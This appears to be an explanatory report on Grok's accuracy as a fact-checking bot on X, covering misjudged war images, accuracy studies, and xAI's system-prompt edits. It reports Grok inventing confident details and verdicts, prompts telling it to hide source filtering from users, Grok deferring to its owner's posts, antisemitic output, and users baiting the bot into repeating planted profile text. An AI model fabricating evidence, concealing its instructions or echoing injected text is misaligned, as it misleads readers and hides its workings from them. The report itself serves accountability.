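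The detail in these answers probably made them more convincing. A user who reads "10 August 2014, near Sinjar" is likely to assume the bot found a record of the photo, because people seldom give an exact date unless they have looked it up. But a language model can produce an exact date and place as easily as a vague guess, so an exact date is no reason to trust a reply that doesn't link to the original photo.

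Each time, Grok mistook a new picture for an old one. One possible reason is that fact-checkers often expose recycled war photos and seldom write about genuine ones, so a model trained on their articles may expect a questioned photo to be old. The instruction to be "extremely skeptical", which xAI published in May 2025, could have had the same effect if it was still in force. The case reports are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and neither would explain why Grok accepted the fake airport as real in nearly a third of its replies.

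### Other misread footage, and the effect of language

Reporters have collected many shorter examples of the same kind.

| Material | What it was | Grok's answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, May 2025 | A deepfake | No evidence that it was AI-generated | Chandra |
| Street scene with flags, March 2026 | Tehran | Italy, because of the Italian flags (Iran's flag has the same three colors) | RTÉ |
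| Destruction presented as Iranian strikes on Israel, 2026 | An earlier Israeli strike in Gaza | Recent footage from Tehran | ASL19 |
| Missile with a message about "Epstein Island victims", 2026 | An AI-generated image with added text | The writing meant "Death to Israel" | ASL19 |
| People pledging loyalty to a cardboard figure of Mojtaba Khamenei, 2026 | An AI-generated video | Fabricated in some replies, real in others | ASL19 |

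A chatbot's answer can also change with the language of the question. ASL19 describes an AI-generated video of missiles raining down on a city, with no sound when they land. When users asked about it in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date. When they asked in Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza. Speakers of the two languages got different false accounts of the video, and few would have seen both.

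Mahadevan recommends asking a chatbot only about what is visible in a picture, such as the text on signs or which parts are too blurred to identify, and avoiding "Is this real?", because that question prompts the model to guess beyond the picture. The question people on X most often ask Grok is similar.

Grok also gave inconsistent answers about who ran certain accounts. During the fighting in June 2025, an account called Daily Iran Military posted popular updates, and people asked whether it belonged to the Iranian armed forces. Grok called it the official account in one reply and denied this in another, although the account's profile described it as a commentary account. Grok was similarly inconsistent about a second account with an official-sounding name. DFRLab notes that both had the blue checkmark that once marked verified accounts, which may have added to users' confusion.

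### Photos, a shooting and ballots in American politics

In June 2025, President Trump sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs of soldiers sleeping on a crowded floor and accused Trump of disrespecting them. Users asked Grok whether the pictures were real. The photos were genuine, but one of these users told Newsom "You're sharing fake photos" and attached a screenshot of Grok's answer, which referred to a reverse image search, according to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*. Mentioning a search made the answer look like a professional check, but readers could not see whether Grok had run the search or what it had found.

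Three months later a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a public event, and video of the shooting spread immediately. Grok told a user that Kirk had taken a "roast" in stride and would survive it easily. When another user objected that the bullet had gone through Kirk's neck, Grok answered that the clip was a meme with edited effects. Futurism reported that Grok eventually began to correct itself. Mantzarlis lists further errors about breaking news events, including the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney and the killing of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis.

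In an earlier case, before the 2024 US presidential election, Grok falsely claimed that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, had missed the deadlines to appear on the ballot in nine states. Official election calendars could have settled the question, which involved no image. X users could not yet tag Grok in threads, so an answer spread only if the person who got it shared it. Today a user could tag Grok and get the same kind of answer directly under a candidate's post.

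In September 2026 Trump held a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and a photograph of the head table went viral the next morning. It seemed to show Musk balancing cutlery on a finger. In *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, Novak (2026) asked several chatbots about the picture. Grok replied that it was real, gave the date, the hosts and the room, and wrote that Musk's place matched the official seating. When asked again, it replied that it was sure and saw no sign of manipulation.

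The picture was an altered version of a Getty Images photograph already online. Grok's evidence was about the dinner rather than the picture, just as its evidence for the collapsing buildings had been about the missile attack. Google's Gemini detected that the fork and spoon in Musk's hand were warped and fused. ChatGPT also identified the picture as fake, while Microsoft's Copilot answered that there was not enough evidence either way. The fake made Musk look foolish, so bias in favor of Grok's owner can hardly explain why Grok defended it.

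The other chatbots had done worse ten days earlier. For *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, Novak asked several of them about an AI-generated image of the president with an aide on a golf course. Claude leaned towards calling it real because the lighting was consistent and the hands looked normal. Copilot and ChatGPT gave similar answers. Gemini said the image lacked the invisible watermark that Google's tools add, but that AI might still have made it. Looking for visual flaws works only if the image has some. The dinner photo was an easier test because the original was available for comparison. Two pictures, each tried a few times, are far too few to rank the chatbots.

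### Baiting the bot

Some users tag Grok to get a particular sentence published under its name rather than to check a fact. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes an X account, labelled as parody, that posted made-up New York Post headlines and tagged Grok to ask about them. One headline said that a terrorist had slashed a Jewish teacher. In the caption, the account claimed that the teacher had faked the attack and demanded a yes or no answer. The picture of the man came from a 2016 magazine article about kidney donation. A one-word "no" would reject the caption's claim but would not tell readers that the headline was invented and the photo was unrelated.

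Another post paired a headline about the man who rewrote Australia's rules on abortion, gay sex and marijuana with a request for Grok to start with his religious background. The picture came from a Sydney newspaper's article about a former government minister. The apparent aim of such posts is to get the chatbot to bring up whether someone is Jewish, so that an antisemitic insinuation seems to come from a neutral machine. Some of the fake headlines referred to things that had happened, which makes it harder to dismiss them all. Many lacked the account's watermark, so people who saw copies elsewhere would not have known they began as self-described parody.

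In August 2026, users got Grok to post a baseless criminal accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination. They had put the text in their own profiles, and the bot repeated it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026). Grok published their words under its own name without judging any factual claim, but a screenshot of such a post looks the same as a screenshot of a verdict. Reading the request, the thread and the user's profile is therefore necessary before treating a strange reply as evidence of what Grok "thinks".

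The man who posted the fake airport tried a milder version of this by daring people to ask Grok, which made him look confident. The bot's first answer to him was correct, but the challenge did him little harm because nearly a third of the replies supported him before the note appeared.

### Cautious answers, and why the cases give no error rate

On 13 June 2025 an X user claimed that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. The post received more than four million views. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies to users who asked about the claim, and Grok consistently said it could not verify it. Grok, probably running the same model, gave contradictory answers about the airport during the same days.

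The claim about Qaani suited a cautious answer because it was a sentence about a named person, with no picture to interpret, and a search would have found plenty of talk but no confirmation. Grok could still have given a better answer than "cannot verify", which left open the possibility that the claim was true. The claim's author had made it earlier as an April Fool's joke, and mentioning this would have given readers a reason to disbelieve it.

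Most case reports contain nothing like the Qaani example, because fact-checkers look for wrong answers under popular posts and a correct answer is rarely news. Grok did roughly 44,000 English-language fact-checks a day in autumn 2025. An error rate of 1% would mean about 440 wrong answers a day, more than enough to supply every article cited here, and the articles might look much the same if the rate were 30%, or about 13,000 a day. Even DFRLab's 31% error rate covers only one post, which the researchers picked because it was both fake and popular.

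The selection also favors photos and videos. Nearly all the cases above involve one, but only about 5% of the answered calls that Wack and Warren coded in early 2026 asked whether an image or video was authentic. The share is probably higher in wartime. Grok fails in about half of its checks of images and videos, according to Laboratorio de Periodismo Luca de Tena's *Grok falla en la mitad de las verificaciones de imágenes y vídeos* (2026), while Mantzarlis reads the research as suggesting that its assessments are more often right than wrong at scale. Both can be true, because if images and videos are the subject of 5% of checks and Grok gets half of those wrong, they add only 2.5 percentage points to its overall error rate.

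## Accuracy tests against fact-checkers and other models

To estimate an error rate, researchers have to select posts without knowing how Grok answered them. They also need something to compare the answers with, and most disputed posts on X have no official ruling. One method is to hire fact-checkers to rate the same posts and calculate the agreement rate, which is how often the chatbot and a person give the same rating. A cheaper method is to replace the fact-checkers with a second AI model. Researchers can also write their own questions, using news articles that contain the answers or rumors that have already been disproved. These methods measure different things, and the results for Grok range from about 55% to 95%.

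### Grok and three fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues, who counted the fact-check requests on X, also tested the answers. The September 2026 version of their study covers 188 posts that both Grok and Perplexity had answered, according to Wack and Warren. Three hired fact-checkers rated the posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3's rating matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers' ratings matched each other 59.3% of the time.

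The February version, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts and was less favorable. Grok's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's bot 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. Grok's gap to the humans shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4 between the two versions, but this doesn't mean the bot improved. If each post counts as one comparison, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points, and a sample of 188 about seven. The larger sample deserves more weight, though Grok could still be several points worse than a human fact-checker, or slightly better.

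### What 59% agreement means

An agreement rate of 58% is better than it looks, because fact-checkers also disagree with each other. When two of them rate a post differently, a chatbot that matches one must differ from the other. The rate at which fact-checkers agree therefore sets a practical ceiling on any chatbot's score in this kind of test.

The ceiling is somewhat higher than 59.3%, because fact-checkers make mistakes that a better judge would avoid. Suppose that every post has one right rating, that each fact-checker finds it with probability p, and that mistakes fall evenly on the two wrong ratings. Two fact-checkers then agree if both are right or both make the same mistake:

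p² + (1 − p)²/2 = 0.593

This gives p ≈ 0.75, so a chatbot that was always right would agree with a given fact-checker about 75% of the time. On the same assumptions, Grok's 57.9% would mean it was right on about 73% of posts. The February figures give 79% for the fact-checkers and 65% for Grok's bot.

These conversions are rough. Fact-checkers who read the same sources may make the same mistakes, which would make them less accurate than their agreement suggests. Some posts also have no single right rating. If a post combines a correct number with an unfair conclusion, one fact-checker may rate the number and another the conclusion. The sample also leaves out many easy cases because it includes only posts that somebody doubted.

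The middle rating probably causes much of the disagreement. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies by verdict into true, false, mixed and declined. They only had to identify Grok's verdict, not judge whether it was right, but they agreed on just 84% of the replies. Among the 72 replies that both labelled either true or false, they agreed on 99%.

The two bots differ from each other in a similar way. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. On the remaining 33.8%, the disagreement was milder, with only one bot giving a definite verdict.

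Flat contradictions between the two bots reveal errors without a fact-checker, because if a claim is either true or false, one of the bots must be wrong about it. The bots flatly contradicted each other on 13.6% of shared posts, so their average rate of wrong true-or-false verdicts is at least half that, or 6.8% of shared posts. It could be much higher, since the bots can also agree on a wrong verdict.

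### Why the model did better outside X

Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok through the API, which lets developers send requests directly to a model. These versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did, and their agreement rate did not differ significantly from the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

Timing may explain part of this. In Wack and Warren's sample, half of Grok's replies appeared within 59 seconds of the call, when there may have been little to find. A model given the same post weeks later may find reporting and fact-checks published since. It also has an easier task, because a researcher can supply one claim and request a rating, while the bot has to work out what "this" refers to and write a short conversational reply under xAI's system prompt. Researchers then have to infer a rating from that reply. The API versions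 may also have included newer models.

If the bot did worse because of its instructions or format, the company could fix that. But if the API versions did better because they had later material, users on X could not have received those answers when they asked.

Testing through an API can also make a chatbot look worse than the version most people use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found false answers in API tests of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Google replied that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. Full Fact acknowledged that it could not tell which versions people were using in apps or online. The news audits below may not reflect the answers people get on X either, because none of them scored the account that people tag there.

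### Verdicts, refusals and sources

Wack and Warren's data from January and February 2026 are the best available on the verdicts people get from Grok. Grok answered questions about 24,439 of the posts in their final sample. It judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the other 2.1%. The near-even split between true and false shows that Grok doesn't simply confirm or reject whatever people ask about, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate, because random verdicts could split the same way.

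Posts that Grok rated false attracted more calls than posts it rated true. Verdicts of "true" made up 51.4% of clear verdicts when each post was counted once, and 46.9% when each call was counted separately.

The refusal rate is probably an underestimate. Claude sorted the replies, and two people also coded 100 of them. Among those 100, Claude found one refusal, while the human coders found seven and six. Claude also labeled more replies "mixed" than either coder did. If those 100 replies are typical, Grok declines to judge about 6% of the time.

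Chatbots that decline fewer questions can make more errors, since "I can't tell yet" is often the most accurate reply when a story has just broken. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that leading chatbots spread false claims in 35% of its tests on controversial news topics in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year the chatbots largely stopped declining to answer.

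Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers in threads named a source, even when they counted the name of an outlet or institution without a link. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) told six chatbots to cite what they had consulted, and Grok 4 gave at least one link in 88.1% of its answers. The low share on X is therefore probably due to the short format and the bot's instructions.

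More links would let readers check an answer but would not necessarily make it more accurate. Among the six chatbots, Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relation between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave links least often but had the third-best accuracy.

### A second model as judge

Wack and Warren also had a search-based model from Perplexity judge a sample of 600 cases, 200 each from those Grok had rated true, false and mixed. The model received each post's text, date and author, but not Grok's answer, and assessed whether the central claim was accurate. Among the cases it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" verdicts. With unresolved cases included in the totals, the figures are 74.5% and 71%.

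It also resolved 167 of Grok's mixed verdicts, finding the central claim accurate in 100 and inaccurate in 67. This may be partly because it was instructed to ignore loose wording, rounded figures and missing context, any of which could have led Grok to a mixed verdict. But a reader who assumes that "mixed" means false would often be mistaken.

These rates are much higher than the 52.6% agreement between the two bots on X, mainly because they exclude the middle verdict. The two studies' results are broadly similar when only definite verdicts are counted. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok and Perplexity's model contradicted each other in 64 of the 355 cases (18%) where both chose a side. The comparable figure for the two bots in *@Grok Is This True?* is at least 21%, because they contradicted each other on 13.6% of posts and agreed on a definite verdict for at most 52.6%.

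Agreement between models is weak evidence that either is right, because language models learn from overlapping text and search the same web. When both find the same widely copied false report, they are likely to make the same mistake, which raises the agreement rate. If two equally accurate models made their mistakes independently, 82% agreement on true-or-false questions would mean that each was right about 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Wack and Warren acknowledge that their figures overstate accuracy wherever the two models err in the same direction.

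In June 2025, for example, a story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim first appeared online, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also rated it true, and Perplexity's post cited "multiple credible reports". Because those two verdicts matched, they would have counted as a success in an agreement test.

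A model's stated confidence is not much help either. Lenz Research compared five leading models on 1,000 claims submitted by users and found that they were highly confident in most of their answers but did not disagree any less often as a result. Their verdicts matched far more often when all five were confident, but someone who asks only one chatbot can't know whether the others are confident too.

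Community Notes provide a larger human comparison. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that in the first version of Renault and colleagues' study, the two bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading.

### Questions about the day's news

Suzgun and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they didn't need a judge. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they used a model to write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages, then asked six chatbots with web search to answer them. Grok 4 chose the right option 95.0% of the time, compared with 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 85.0% for GPT-5.

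When the researchers ran the test without answer options on one day in April, average accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points. Grok's fell by 13 points, which would put it at about 82% if that day was typical. People who ask Grok a question on X don't give it a list of options, so the lower figure is more relevant.

Some of Grok's lead over GPT-5 may also come from easier access to the source. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 and Claude almost never did. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and the researchers think much of the difference in citations comes from how companies treat such restrictions.

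Three AI models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, and most came from not finding the right page. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in 32.7% it had answered from a page about the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The chatbot had misread the correct source in only 3.3% of cases.

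Grok made a similar mistake with the AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv. In both cases the chatbot accurately reported a real source that did not answer the question. Such errors are hard to notice because a reader who follows the link finds a respectable article on the right topic.

Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have exaggerated the preference for English pages. Still, about half of the calls to Grok on X are in languages other than English, and the tests against fact-checkers covered none of them.

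The researchers then switched off web search for the questions about the United States and Canada. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 per day on 25 daily questions, so its accuracy fell from about 97% to 51%, the largest drop of any model tested. Random guessing would have scored 20%.

### Questions that contain a mistake

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. To test how chatbots handle such errors, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 questions, such as who had provided a statistic, and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". For example, an article about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe described the nine people who died, but the question asked for the makeup of the group of six survivors. One of the wrong options repeated the description of the dead.

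Four models that had answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly now managed between 19% and 70%. The researchers also recorded whether each model had pointed out or corrected the false premise in its reasoning. The full set of results, including those for Gemini that Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives, is as follows:

| Model | Noticed the false premise | Final answer correct |
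|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Grok gave the most correct final answers, but it missed about four in ten false premises, and Gemini and Claude noticed them more often. Noticing may be more valuable in a public thread, because a reply that begins by correcting the premise (for example, by pointing out that an article described the dead, not the survivors) warns everyone who reads it, even if the bot then gets something else wrong.

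The researchers wrote the questions in English and designed them to mislead, so these rates do not predict how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. The wording of a question also matters. Asking "@grok is this true?" directs the bot to the claim itself, which should make a false one easier to catch. The bot is more likely to accept a false claim when the user takes it for granted and asks for more detail, as people often do when they want support for an argument.

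### When every claim is false

In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported a better result for leading questions. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the events had happened, and the other assumed they had. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots, including Grok. When it asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

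On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it corrected the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so muddled answers failed. Meta AI, for instance, presented a fabricated story about Ukrainian soldiers as a report by the French magazine *Le Point*, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Answers on X are seldom that long, so they might omit such a caveat.

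NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers a similar test from January, in which 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims from the news just over 28% of the time. This is close to the failure rate of about 25% in NPR's test, though the two tests used different claims and chatbots. NewsGuard treats its result as a warning, while NPR's headline was that the chatbots "did surprisingly well". NPR was more positive because it also checked search engines, and the chatbots left a false story entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did.

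Every claim in both tests was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have received a perfect score. Neither test could detect whether a chatbot wrongly rejects true claims, as Grok did with the genuine photographs from Gaza. Clear verdicts on X are split almost evenly between true and false, so a test of an in-thread chatbot needs both kinds of claim.

### First in one test, last in another

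Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* ranks the chatbots very differently from the Stanford audit. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, gave four chatbots 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs in the months before May 2026. It found at least one factual error in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. On election questions, Grok's error rate was nearly 52%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

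Much of the contrast for Grok could come from how the two studies scored answers. Suzgun and colleagues scored one fact per question, while Forum AI counted an answer as wrong if it contained any error. If a chatbot gets each fact right 95% of the time, an answer with 11 independent facts will contain at least one error 43% of the time, because 1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43. An answer with three facts, as in a short reply on X, would contain one 14% of the time.

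This does not explain why ChatGPT came out so far ahead. The studies may have used different versions of it, and Forum AI's questions did not depend on access to the BBC. Forum AI also used AI judges to grade the answers, and they agreed with its panel of experts 86% of the time. Judges that disagree with experts in 14% of cases cannot precisely measure an error rate of 9%. Grok's overall rank among chatbots is therefore uncertain.

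### Why breaking news is worse

The effect of timing is clearer. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that the error rate in Forum AI's test was 26% for questions that do not depend on recent events, 44% for breaking news, and 45% for Iran and war powers. Tech Brew (2025) describes a study by European broadcasters that also found assistants struggled with fast-moving stories.

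Questions about voting in the United States are at the other extreme, because official websites have already settled the answers. States United's *AI and Elections* describes two rounds of these questions. In the first, in late 2025, Google's AI answers were wrong 6.9% of the time and ChatGPT's were wrong 8.2% of the time. In the second, in early 2026, neither made a verifiable factual error.

The average error rate therefore depends heavily on what people ask about. Forum AI's overall error rate of about 30% implies that breaking news made up roughly 22% of its questions, since 0.22 × 44% + 0.78 × 26% ≈ 30%. If breaking news made up 80% of questions, as it might on the first day of a war, the same chatbots would have an error rate of about 40%.

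Even this may understate the problem in the first hour. Suzgun and colleagues asked about events on the day they happened, but only after a BBC journalist had established the answer and published it. The person who asked Grok about the school in Minab asked while journalists were still working out where the video came from. Grok's score of 51% without web search gives some idea of how it performs when there is no good article to find. It may do worse on X, because a search can return posts that repeat the false claim. Cameron Martel, a misinformation researcher whom Glauser interviewed, considers AI very helpful against often-repeated myths and well-debunked conspiracy theories, but warns that a language model has no existing body of information about an event that is still unfolding.

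Tests that give each post equal weight also hide how errors cluster. In Wack and Warren's sample, which covered a tenth of the calls, Grok gave both true and false verdicts on 233 of 19,042 posts, or about 1%. Most of the 19,042 had only one clear verdict in the sample, so they could not show a contradiction. At most 4,530 had two or more, and Grok contradicted itself on at least 5% of those.

Popular posts attract many more requests for a chatbot to check them, and each reply is another chance to be wrong. DFRLab found hundreds of Grok's replies under the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport, but in a test like Renault and colleagues', that video would be one post out of 188. A single reply picked from the hours before the Community Note appeared would have had about a two-in-three chance of not confirming the fake.

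## Published instructions and repeat tests show how far the owner shapes the answers

A chatbot's average error rate doesn't show whether its mistakes fall evenly on everyone or mostly help one party. Such a slant is a bigger worry with Grok than with Perplexity's bot, because Musk argues about politics on the same platform, complains in public about answers he dislikes, and controls the company that can change them.

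### Where the owner can intervene

The company's influence begins in training. Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* how a model that can only continue a text becomes an assistant. Developers first train it on questions paired with good answers. The model then writes several answers to each of many thousands of prompts, and people rank them using the company's rules and their own judgment. Further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they ranked highly. If raters marked down every answer that relied on a government agency, the model would probably rely less on such agencies even on topics the raters never saw.

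The system prompt is quicker to change because the company only has to edit text. The company can also decide which sources retrieval favors, or block certain replies with a filter before they appear. As owner of the platform, it can suspend the chatbot's account, as X briefly did in August 2025 after Grok posted about Gaza. X could also suspend Perplexity's bot.

Timoneda points out that outsiders usually can't tell which of these steps produced an answer. The system prompt is a partial exception, because xAI has published versions of it and users have extracted others from Grok. Most documented cases therefore involve prompts, but training may matter just as much.

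### Two changes that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 3, X users asked it who spreads the most misinformation. The reasoning it displayed included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he attributed it to someone who had come from OpenAI and had not asked anyone for approval. He added that Musk was not involved and that the company reversed the change once users pointed it out.

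The instruction removed the evidence for one conclusion rather than telling Grok what to conclude, so someone who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Grok did not yet reply to users who tagged it in X's threads, where its reasoning is not shown.

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes its reply to a user who asked whether a post had a pitcher's pay right. The reply did not mention baseball, but it did say that South African courts had rejected the "white genocide" narrative. The change seems to have affected the subject of the replies more than their conclusion.

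xAI announced that the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. It promised to stop employees from editing prompts without review and to publish the prompts on GitHub. No outsider can check whether either employee acted alone. Even if both did, one person was able to change the answers of a public fact-checking bot without a colleague's approval, twice in three months.

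### Musk's complaint about the media

In June 2025, Grok told a user that political violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support this. Another user objected that the bot was too progressive, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the exchange. On 21 June, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. Czopek found replies claiming that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unclear whether xAI trained on any of the replies.

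Musk's complaint has some basis, since chatbots do repeat widely copied errors, such as the story about Chinese cargo planes flying to Iran. But telling a bot to distrust the media doesn't give it better sources. If it discounts news reports on a breaking story, it has mainly posts on X to rely on.

xAI's published instructions had already moved in this direction. In May they warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. Over the weekend of 4 July, the company went further. Willison copied the new lines from its GitHub repository. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, the model was to look for sources "representing all parties" and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The next sentence was "No need to repeat this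 to the user." Another line told it that a response "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

The sentence about not repeating this to the user is a problem for a fact-checking bot, because someone who reads in a thread that a statistic is misleading can't know that the bot was told to assume press commentary is biased. Grok seldom names its sources in threads, so a change in which ones it relies on would be hard to notice.

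Musk also had individual answers changed. When a user asked Grok in July to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." The next day a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. The question has no factual answer, but the episode suggests how quickly an owner's complaint can change what the public bot says.

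### The antisemitic replies of 8 July

On 8 July 2025, a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a flood at a Christian camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism", and told another user that Adolf Hitler would be the best historical figure to deal with the problem. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took Grok offline, and Musk wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts".

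Willison first suspected the new lines about media bias and political incorrectness. xAI then removed lines and compared the results to find which instructions were responsible. It blamed the instructions about tone and engagement, as well as a line that had never appeared on GitHub, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation. Bicking argued that other companies' models can't be made to espouse Nazism by changing a few sentences. The prompt and the training probably both contributed. xAI's tests indicate that the wording triggered the replies, but a model with stricter training might not have followed it.

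### Searching for the owner's opinion

xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. Within a day or so, users who asked the chat assistant about controversial subjects could watch it search X for posts by Musk. One of its queries was "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza)".

The news agency AFP also tried this, in a report that SpaceDaily carried. When a user asked for a one-word answer about whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok first consulted Musk's posts. When the user asked about the election for mayor of New York, it looked at polls and then searched for Musk's view, but his latest posts did not mention the race. It still wrote that the Democratic candidate's plans "could conflict with Elon's vision". It did not refer to Musk for most questions, though.

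xAI explained that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was a product of xAI, and so searched for what the company or Musk had said. On 15 July, Willison recorded the line xAI had added to stop this. It began "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and ruled out relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

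If that explanation is right, nobody at xAI told the model to consult Musk, and an owner's opinions can influence a chatbot's answers even when no instruction mentions them. Anyone checking the published prompts would then find nothing wrong. People noticed the behavior because the chat assistant displays its searches, which replies in threads on X don't do. But users who ask "is this true?" want to know about a claim rather than the bot's opinion, so the model has less reason to look for Musk's.

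SpaceXAI says its public repository holds the prompts for both the chat assistant and the bot on X. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints a version of the Grok 4 prompt that allows the model to ignore a user's attempt to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question and look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. The repository remained public in 2026, and SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org* lists its separate files for different features. But the public prompts stopped changing in November 2025, so they don't record any later attempt to adjust the bot's politics.

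### The New York Times test

Individual answers are weak evidence of a slant, because a chatbot may answer differently the next time. In 2025 The New York Times tested Grok more systematically, using the API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Reporters reconstructed earlier versions of the bot by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

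The question about political violence shows how much the prompt could change an answer. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the prompt from 6 July, it replied that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Its answer in June was about how deadly the violence was, so both answers could be true, since one side can be responsible for more incidents and the other for more deaths. A new instruction can change which side looks worse by changing what the bot counts, even if every number it gives is correct.

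By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData quotes. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic replies moved the answers sharply left, and that xAI reversed this a few days later. In an example from The Decoder, Grok answered on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but on 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and stated that there were two.

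Chance could plausibly explain the overall count. At least 21 of the 41 answers moved right, and about 14 moved left. If each of those 35 answers had moved left or right at random, 21 or more would have moved right about 16% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the pattern by subject, since the economic answers mostly moved one way and the social answers the other. This pattern also suggests that xAI could change the answers without getting a consistent result. If the company wanted Grok to be more conservative on every subject, the prompts partly failed.

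The main strength of this method is that researchers change only the prompt, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from it. The Times also tested a version sold to businesses without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Together these results are good evidence that a few sentences can shift a model's political answers without new training.

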